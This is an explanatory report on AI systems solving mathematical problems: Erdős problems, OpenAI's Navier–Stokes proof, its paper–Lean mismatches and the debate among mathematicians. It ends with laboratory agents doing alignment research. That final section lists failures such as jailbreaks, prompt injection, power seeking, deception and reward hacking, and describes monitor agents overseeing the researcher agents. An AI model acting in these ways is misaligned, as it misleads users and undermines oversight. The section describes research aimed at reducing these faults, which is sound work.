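To test this, the proof compares how often each prime p divides the two numbers. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times p divides (2m)!/(m! m!) equals the number of carries in adding m to itself in base p. For m = 3 and p = 2, the sum is 11 + 11 = 110 in binary, with two carries, and 2 divides 6!/(3! 3!) = 20 exactly twice. Primes above 2k cause no difficulty. For each smaller prime, the proof bounds how many values of m between M and 2M produce too few carries or have a nearby number divisible by an unusually high power of p. When M is large, the bad values for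 all these smaller primes together don't fill the range, so at least one m works for every prime.

Some participants believed that the second proof had relied on a person's mathematical observation, which would mean that the AI systems had not solved the problem alone. The Lean file could not settle this, because it contains the proof but not the conversation that led to it. Barreto explained that he hadn't given the systems any such observation, and the mathematician Terence Tao vouched that they had produced the result autonomously. A participant called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this one. The community then accepted 728 as the first Erdős problem that AI had fully solved autonomously.

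People also had to make the proof readable. Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT to translate a simplified version of the Lean file into ordinary mathematics, and checked the text by hand. Carl Pomerance, who had published on closely related questions in 2015, replied on 11 January that modifying his own argument should give a similar result, and then wrote it up. The result was new, as far as anyone knows, but Barreto stresses that the AI argument closely follows earlier human work.

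### What a claim of autonomy has to record

The two AI systems found and formalised the proof, but people chose the problem, decided how to interpret it and asked for another attempt when the first fell short. Whether this counts as autonomous depends on the definition, and applying any definition requires a record of what happened. For Problem 728, the participants had to rely on Barreto's explanation.

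A sufficient record would give the exact statement the system received, who wrote it, every prompt and response in order, and any web pages the system read, since an online discussion may contain people's ideas about the proof. It would also list failed runs and any changes people made to the output. The literature search needs its own record of who looked, where and when.

For part of this, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng et al.) proposes a "human-AI interaction card" that sets out the prompts and responses in order. A complete card for Problem 728 would have shown whether Barreto had passed on a human observation.

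They also suggest grading each result on two scales. One classifies the division of work as primarily human, human–AI collaboration or essentially autonomous. The other rates the mathematics as 0 (negligible novelty), 1 (minor novelty), 2 (publishable research), 3 (a major advance) or 4 (a landmark breakthrough). The solutions to Problems 652, 654 and 1040 are essentially autonomous but rate 0, and the solution to 1051 rates 1. None of the team's results rates above 2.

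The novelty rating covers the importance of a result, which King's scale leaves out. But the category of essentially autonomous work is broad enough to include the Erdős solutions, even though people selected the problems, corrected small errors and rewrote the solutions for publication.

### Why the counts are not success rates

Tao started a public wiki that tracks AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In February 2026, Feng and colleagues listed all the new results they knew of that language models had produced autonomously. The list contains eight full solutions, including one to Problem 728, and two partial ones. They left out solutions that turned out to be in the literature. They also left out collaborations between people and AI, so the list includes Aletheia's solution to Problem 1051 but not the later generalisation.

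The totals depend heavily on what is counted. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how an agent run by Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to prove or disprove 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and succeeded with nine. Those nine came from seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants, and only four of the seven were unambiguously solved.

A more basic fault of counting announced solutions is that the count omits failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom call it "a numerator without a denominator". On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from its then unreleased model Astra, including solutions to several Erdős problems. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that it had also tried other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that the company didn't disclose how many. Ten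 successes would be a 50% success rate if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, and 0.5% if it had tried 2,000.

In a 2026 lecture, Tao gave three further reasons why such announcements fall short of a systematic study. Companies often don't disclose the cost or the number of attempts, outsiders don't know how much mathematicians guided the model, and the solution may draw heavily on existing work. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely attempt the same problems under the same conditions.

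The Aletheia run has a denominator, but 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs. *From Solvers to Research* points out that the 13 include solutions Aletheia only located, and the 700 include problems people had already solved.

### A test with a fixed budget

Bloom had criticised the use of his list as a benchmark because the problems differ greatly in difficulty and in how much people have worked on them. But by the summer of 2026, AI had solved famous problems as well as obscure ones. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Bloom considers the solutions to this and two other famous problems a watershed. Quanta Magazine quotes Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, as saying that AI models are dramatically changing mathematical research.

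Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026. For it, Bloom selected the 68 open conjectures he considered the most interesting and apparently difficult. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each of five models attempted every conjecture once, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no human guidance or internet access, but they could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

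A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checked that the submission proved exactly the given statement, used no extra assumptions and left no gaps. People had prepared the Lean statements beforehand. Fifty came from an existing public collection, and Bloom reviewed the other 18, which AI had translated. His review of a statement covers every later attempt to prove or disprove it, whereas the mathematicians on the Aletheia project had to work out after the run which question each candidate had answered.

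A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. The other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, solved none.

Astra proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, for $247, and disproved problem 74 for $218. Problem 74 is about colouring the points of a network so that linked points always differ. In some networks, two colours are enough for any finite piece once a few links are deleted. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours as a whole, however slowly the number of deletions grows with the size of the piece. Astra proved that three colours are enough if that number grows slowly enough.

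Two successes against none is a small difference, but Epoch's further attempts make luck unlikely to explain it. Counting the original run, Astra solved Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the solutions to each problem, so Astra was not just repeating one lucky idea.

Astra solved three more of the 68 with larger budgets and different settings. One was problem 1, which dates from 1931 and asks about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The powers of 2 have this property, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has it, with a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n, and Astra showed that no such fraction exists. Astra had also disproved the conjecture in the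 main run, but that solution cost $405, so it didn't count.

The main run produced two solutions from 68 attempts at $300 each, so the expected cost of a solution was about $10,000. Across all attempts, Epoch spent more than $220,000 and got five solutions, or about $44,000 each. Neither figure includes Bloom's time. He has written informal explanations of the five solutions, but mathematicians had not yet studied the ideas in them thoroughly.

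The scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. The AI-generated proof about unit distances was 18 pages long in ordinary language, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep result missing from Lean's library. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can find good questions.

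By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The total can't be compared with Astra's 3%, because it combines attempts with different budgets and unknown numbers of failures. Future models' training data may include the published solutions, so Epoch proposes to compare those models only on problems still unsolved when their training data ended.

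## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the manuscripts that followed

A week after Epoch AI released a test that gave models $300 for each Erdős conjecture, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had solved the much more famous Navier–Stokes problem, at a cost of millions of dollars. It published a 166-page paper and a Lean proof on 8 September 2026. Most mathematicians who have commented believe the result is correct, but they have learned little from the paper. In October, a study found that the paper and the Lean proof don't match. By then, OpenAI had also begun to release hundreds of other manuscripts.

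### What OpenAI claimed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and engineers use them to forecast the weather and design aircraft. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, and ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure divided by the density, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any external force, such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law, with the acceleration of each small portion of fluid on the left and the forces on the right. The second means that each portion keeps its volume as it moves.

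In 1934 Jean Leray proved that a flow that starts smooth stays smooth for at least a short time, but he could not prove that it stays smooth forever. As Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains, the motion of a fluid can concentrate energy in ever smaller and faster swirls, while friction spreads the energy out again. If the energy concentrates faster than friction can spread it, the speed can become infinite within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. No real fluid can reach infinite speed, so the equations would stop describing the fluid at a blow-up.

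In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official text lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. A proof of A or B would show that solutions always stay smooth, while a proof of C or D, which allow an external force, would show that a blow-up can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove both C and D.

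The external force makes the problem easier to approach. Anyone can choose a motion u that keeps the fluid's volume constant and then rearrange the first equation to find the force that would produce it:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

But the rules require a smooth force. If the velocity becomes infinite, the terms on the right normally do too, and so does the force. The hard part is finding a motion in which these terms grow without limit but cancel so exactly that what remains is smooth. OpenAI's agents found one in which the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inward, becoming thinner, longer and faster, while its total energy stays finite.

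### How the agents found the proof

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.

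The researchers gave versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem to some groups and C and D to others, so they did not have to decide in advance which answer was right. They also set some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can blow up with no external force. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents produced a proof that they can.

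This success led the researchers to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof. They switched to a newer version of the model when it became available and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these to the other groups in new prompts. The group that found the solution had received such prompts.

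The agents finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. The Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

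People therefore chose the problem, supplied its versions, decided how to allocate computing power and had ideas carried between groups. The agents did the mathematics, and Lean checked it. Because people repeatedly moved information between the groups, the project as a whole fits level 2 on King's scale, workflow autonomy, even though each group worked alone for long periods. OpenAI reports no run without this steering, so, as with EURISKO, nobody can tell from the result how much people contributed.

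### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated with Buckmaster in a personal capacity. They were building on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years working out how to construct an external force that triggers a blow-up. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge worked on this approach for about a year with the help of Anthropic's language models. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can blow up with an external force, and they verified the proof in Lean.

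They published less than a day before OpenAI. In a statement released with the papers, Buckmaster apologised for their unfinished state and said outside pressure had forced him to publish early. He said OpenAI had started on the problem only after hearing about his work, had pressed him to accept publication arrangements he refused, and had twice asked him to remove Alpöge from a paper because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher named in the statement, called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said he had followed academic norms.

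OpenAI says it contacted the two mathematicians only after finishing its own proof and the Lean check on 6 September. It believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered to publish at the same time and to recognise their priority in a joint announcement. It then learned that their result was about the Euler equations. It acknowledges that they were first to solve the version with a force.

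The two sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing a rumour. The rumour alone could have helped the company, because a report that someone has solved a problem makes it more reasonable to spend millions of dollars on it. The two sides disagree about what was said afterwards, and the public statements don't settle that.

The other question is whether the mathematicians' unpublished work reached OpenAI's models. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release, and that it accessed no specific user's data. But it says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve the models, though it considers this unlikely. Mestre raised the same concern about Anthropic and his work on enzymes.

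OpenAI points out that its proofs differ greatly from those of Buckmaster and Alpöge, and that its Euler result has no external force. This is good evidence against copying, but weaker evidence against a hint about which approach was promising, since one might leave no trace in the finished proof. However, the agents didn't need unpublished work to think of using a force, because statement C allows one and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a method.

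### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean's acceptance of a proof is reliable only if the file adds no assumptions of its own and never uses "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof. As with the Erdős problems, people also have to check the formal statement. Here they compare its definitions of a smooth flow, a permitted force and finite energy with the Clay Institute's text, which is much less work than reading the whole proof.

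The paper published with a Lean file may also argue differently. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple theorem, that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It quietly found the right factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the file might conclude that the original argument was right.

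This happens because AI systems usually start with a formal statement and a written proof, draft a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, and revise the draft until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this procedure checks that the Lean proof follows the same reasoning as the written one. If the written proof has a mistake, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

### Where OpenAI's paper and code differ

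On 6 October Bastounis and colleagues reported two such mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions of two variables that repeat with period 1 in each. Let N be the operation of differentiating in one particular direction. The lemma reverses it: given a function F with an average of zero, it finds the function N⁻¹F whose derivative in that direction is F. Later steps depend on how large this function and its derivatives can be. Writing ‖F‖ₘ for the largest size of F or any of its derivatives up to order m, the two versions are

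paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K are constants that depend on m. To control m derivatives of the answer, the paper needs four more derivatives of F, and the Lean proof needs five.

The difference comes from the two calculations. The paper writes F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. Reversing N can enlarge wave k by up to a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by m more factors of that size. Bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F mean that wave k was at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4) to begin with. The result is therefore at most a constant times

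(1 + |k|)^(1 + m − (m + 4)) = (1 + |k|)^−3

The number of pairs k at a distance of about r from zero grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³ = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof requires one more derivative of F, which gives a power of −4 instead of −3. That sum is also finite, but the extra assumption makes the Lean result weaker than the one the paper claims.

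The other mismatch is in the proof of Lemma 10.5, which shows that two solutions of the constructed problem must have the same velocity. A result like this is needed because a blow-up in one solution proves statement C only if no other solution with the same starting point and force stays smooth. At one step, the paper bounds a term involving the pressure using the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the bound in Lean also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space. The paper also relies on a theorem from the literature that the Lean proof does not use.

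Neither example shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether it is. They conclude that the Lean check can't establish that the paper is correct, so the paper needs the same peer review as any other. This matters to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work, because Lean has confirmed only the weaker version.

The study also argues more generally that translating mathematical texts faithfully is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding for every computer program whether it will ever stop, which no program can solve. This applies to a method that must work on every possible text, so people can still compare a single paper with its code. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team found the discrepancy after two weeks of detailed checking. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which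 passages they doubted, it described each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes. AI may therefore make such comparisons much faster, although a person still has to confirm what it finds, and it might do less well without being told where to look.

OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy and said its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who led the study at the University of Cambridge, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If he is right, the theorem is true, but it is still uncertain whether the paper also proves it.

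### Whether it was the right problem

Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that several specialists accept that the proof meets the Clay Institute's conditions but say it doesn't answer the question they care about, which is whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion, without a specially designed force. On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not".

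This resembles Aletheia's 50 valid arguments about the wrong versions of Erdős problems. The official Navier–Stokes text, however, had offered statement C since 2000, so the agents did not misread the question. The people who wrote that text had allowed an answer that most specialists were not looking for, and Lean can't detect that kind of problem.

Independent review was still going on in mid-October. The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reported that several groups were working through the paper and code, and that mathematicians still disagreed about whether OpenAI had solved the problem. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

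On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up without external force. If it is correct, it answers the question Silvestre considers the main one. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate the two had not yet released. Nobody outside the team had reported checking that the formal statement expresses the real problem.

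### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. A family may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company removed three manuscripts the next day after someone found a sign error in a proof, leaving 719. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct arguments or clarify conditions.

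About 42% of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, Lean checked roughly 156 results and did not check roughly 216. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI removed or revised make up 2.4% of the original 722, but this is not an error rate, because mathematicians had examined few of the others. Even a manuscript with a Lean version may contain mistakes, because its text can differ from the code, as the Navier–Stokes case shows.

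The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted that mathematicians had confirmed neither.

OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 families equal about 9% of that number, but this is not a success rate because the company published only the results it considered significant, more than half of the main results have no Lean proof, and a family does not necessarily correspond to one problem.

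Most results came from one agent answering one prompt, and the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the work on the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture were exceptions to the standard procedure, and that people edited the zeta paper to make it more readable. If the description of the other results is accurate, people supplied the problem and later selected the results, which is much less than they did in the Navier–Stokes project. But OpenAI did not publish the prompts, and nobody outside the company can run the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat claims about single agents as unverified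 until others can replicate them.

### Three claims in late October

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It published the first, in harmonic analysis, for anyone to study. For the other two, in computer science and physics, it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organise groups to examine and explain the work.

The harmonic analysis result proves Christopher Sogge's 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves even out when averaged over time. OpenAI says the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. In 1917 Soichi Kakeya asked how small an area a needle needs to turn around, and it turns out the area can be as small as anyone likes. The modern conjecture is that a set containing a needle in every direction must have the full dimension of the space it is in, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians had previously proved this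 only in up to three dimensions.

The computer science result is that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns the task of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰ for n = 100. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but according to the hypothesis, the time any method needs for the hardest formulas must still grow at least as fast as cⁿ for some fixed c greater than 1. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that the model found a refutation on 16 October and that a Lean version existed a day later. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis, agreed to review the work with Ryan Williams of MIT.

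A refutation would not provide a practical algorithm, because a running time that grows more slowly than every cⁿ can still be far too long. OpenAI said turning the result into better algorithms would require significant further research, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*.

The physics result concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the forces between elementary particles. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI claimed a proof of existence but did not release the 1,147-page document. It left the decision about release to five physicists: David Gross, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. They said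 they wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

The group later published the Lean code with an assessment, but not the document. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, calls OpenAI's claim about the Millennium problem extremely misleading. The official problem text, which Jaffe wrote with Edward Witten, excludes existence proofs by compactness unless they establish properties of the limit. A compactness argument takes a sequence of approximations to the theory and shows that some of them must approach a limit, but does not by itself show what that limit is like. The post argues that OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind.

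OpenAI had claimed only part of the problem, and a compactness proof can be correct and useful. But if the post is right, the result doesn't solve even the existence part of the official problem.

The post also argues that keeping the document secret no longer makes sense, because other groups used AI agents to write explanations of the Lean code within hours of its release. Those explanations may be useful, but no one can tell from them whether the withheld document is right. At best, they describe the proof in the code, and someone still has to check that they do so faithfully.

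### The objection from mathematicians

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics.

1. The aim of mathematics is to understand structures, not to collect true statements.
2. Solving famous problems has served this aim because a solution used to be a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified these ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook.
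3. AI companies treat the problems as a benchmark and announce solutions in a hurry, without isolating the new ideas, writing them up properly or citing the work they depend on.
4. An idea from an AI system becomes part of mathematics only if people are willing to develop it. If solutions arrive faster than people can do this, the chain that passes ideas from one mathematician to another breaks.

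The medallists conclude that the companies' goals conflict with those of mathematics, and that mass-producing answers could harm the field. They accept that AI could also improve mathematical understanding, depending on what the people who control it decide.

The first step is about values, and the medallists may overstate it. An answer can be useful before anyone understands the proof. Hundreds of papers show that some task has no fast algorithm if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Those theorems would remain valid if the hypothesis were false, but they would no longer give researchers a reason to stop looking for a faster algorithm. The Riemann hypothesis is different, since most mathematicians already believe it and mainly want to know why it is true. Even there, a proof would remove an assumption from many other theorems.

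Good evidence supports the third step. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford, one of the signatories, said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his research, said the paper was "not written for humans" but could help the field after serious rewriting.

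Those remarks came only two weeks after the announcement, and the declaration describes digesting a proof as a long process. Mathematicians had also learned something new about fluids from the result by then, since the proof of 18 September showed that the method can't work without an external force. The construction was therefore not completely opaque, at least to three people who worked in the area.

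The concern about speed is harder to answer. If a group of specialists needed a month to understand one family of results (an invented figure), it would need 31 years for the 372 families released in October. Many groups can work at once, but they would have to give up other research. Releasing more proofs doesn't increase the number of people who can understand them, so understanding becomes the slow step, as laboratory work is in biology.

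Models could also affect how students are trained. Supervisors often give students problems to develop their skills. If a model can solve those problems in three hours, the answers lose some of their value as research, although students can still learn by working them out. The declaration says the profession will need to adapt, but not how mathematicians should change the training.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) goes further, calling the release a demonstration of power, not of scholarship, and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its reasons are that mathematicians did not ask for the work, that OpenAI ignored the main recommendation of its own advisory group, and that publishing more than 700 files at once does not advance the subject.

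A result nobody asked for can still be valuable. The complaint about the advisory group is stronger. According to the Association, the group began its first statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. OpenAI then published hundreds of results from such tests, while saying it had drawn on the group's advice.

The proposed boycott could put pressure on OpenAI, but it has a drawback if the medallists are right that AI-generated ideas need mathematicians willing to study them. The manuscripts are already public, and refusing to study them would make them more likely to go unread. But mathematicians could stop working with the company and still read what it has published.

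### OpenAI's changes and their limits

OpenAI announced its advisory group on 21 September, after the medallists' declaration. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, advises companies on how to present and release results. Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration, joined the group. OpenAI said in advance that the group would have no say in how fast the company pursued new mathematics, which explains how OpenAI could consult the group without following its main recommendation.

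According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group also urged companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing. In October OpenAI published the manuscripts, the number of problems attempted, average computing figures and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. It did not publish the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Without the prompts, nobody outside the company can tell whether a person supplied part of an idea, a doubt Barreto had to answer about Problem 728.

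The groups of shepherds address the medallists' fourth step more directly, since their task is to turn a machine's output into something people understand. OpenAI says it will seek no academic credit for its models' discoveries. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, members of the groups will get credit for their own explanations and must make sure earlier researchers are credited too. OpenAI is also funding a conference on the computer science result and giving $5 million to the Simons Foundation for research.

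But the experts are unpaid volunteers, and OpenAI still decides how much work to send them. The arrangement may suit a few major results that the world's leading specialists are willing to help with, but it seems less able to cover the hundreds of manuscripts from 6 October.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in Lean, told a meeting at the Royal Society on 29 October that the laboratories were doing only one part of the job. They could do more of it by checking that each manuscript matches its Lean proof before they publish, and by having people who know the field edit the text. This would slow releases but move some of the work from readers to the company that produced the proofs.

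### Calegari and the separation of proof from understanding

Even a mathematician who helps produce a proof may not fully understand it. On 20 November Alpöge also announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he did not fully follow. He admitted that his summary of those steps "might make zero sense" and that the Lean code was full of unnecessary material.

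Maynard told the New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain the proof was correct. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad's criticism would apply equally to a company and a single mathematician. Making AI research more collaborative would not by itself answer it, because a person can choose the direction of the research and still be unable to explain the result.

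Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge. He wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". He used an image from the mathematician Daniel Litt to compare Alpöge to someone who has found the right book in a library of every possible book. Alpöge has not claimed to have written the book in the usual sense, and other people can now begin to read it. Calegari therefore proposes treating a machine-checked proof, which used to come near the end of the mathematical work, as its start. He tells his students that the goal of mathematics is understanding, not a race to prove something first by pressing a button.

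Calegari and the medallists agree about the aim of mathematics but differ over whether an unexplained proof helps or harms it. Calegari's view is more convincing for a major theorem, which many people will want to explain, than for one of hundreds of minor results that people may never read. His view also depends on mathematicians still getting recognition and jobs for explaining proofs they did not discover. He agrees with Jacob Tsimerman that anyone who does mathematics for personal glory is now in the wrong place, or the wrong time, but universities and prize committees have long rewarded people for being first.

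Alpöge expects that someone will find a simpler argument and that most of his own will prove unnecessary. He has promised to write his argument out properly. As of 24 November, nobody outside his team had reported confirming that the formal statement in his code is the Riemann hypothesis.

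## Anthropic and OpenAI: AI agents in the laboratories' own research

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents searched for enzymes and proved theorems, also use agents to develop their next models. Figures the two companies published in August and September 2026 show that agents now do a large share of this work under human direction, and that people look directly at very little of what the agents do. The figures don't show how much faster the research has become.

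### Ten faults that benchmarks can measure

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic gave agents one problem from this field, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents did better than human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then had agents work on ten common alignment failures.

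| Fault | Behaviour that the agents had to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request disguised to get past safeguards |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data or in a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Stating something under pressure that the model knows to be false |
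| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group determine the content |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing the answer |

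For each fault, four agents first reviewed the literature. Five others, the automated alignment researchers, then looked for a way to train the fault out of a small open-weight model. All nine ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each of the five read the review and the results so far, chose a method and described it in a short paper before testing it, so it couldn't adjust the explanation afterwards. Monitors, also running on Opus 4.8, checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules, which prohibited, for instance, using benchmark data or making the small model imitate a stronger one. If the monitors approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the model. The agents saw each other's results and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours.

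The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the training closed:

share closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

If training raises a score from 0.6 to 0.9, it closes 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap to 1.0. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. Hypothetical shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of about 0.57, but their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.4. A method that left any benchmark no better than before scored zero. The scoring program also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

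According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always worked in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These results are good evidence that the methods changed how the models behaved and did not just raise their scores on particular tests.

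People chose the faults and the benchmarks, the agents devised and tested the methods, and a program scored the results. This fits level 3 on King's scale, closed-loop autonomy. Agents running on the same model did poorly on the open-ended questions set by Kirgis and colleagues, which lacked the fast automatic score this task had.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

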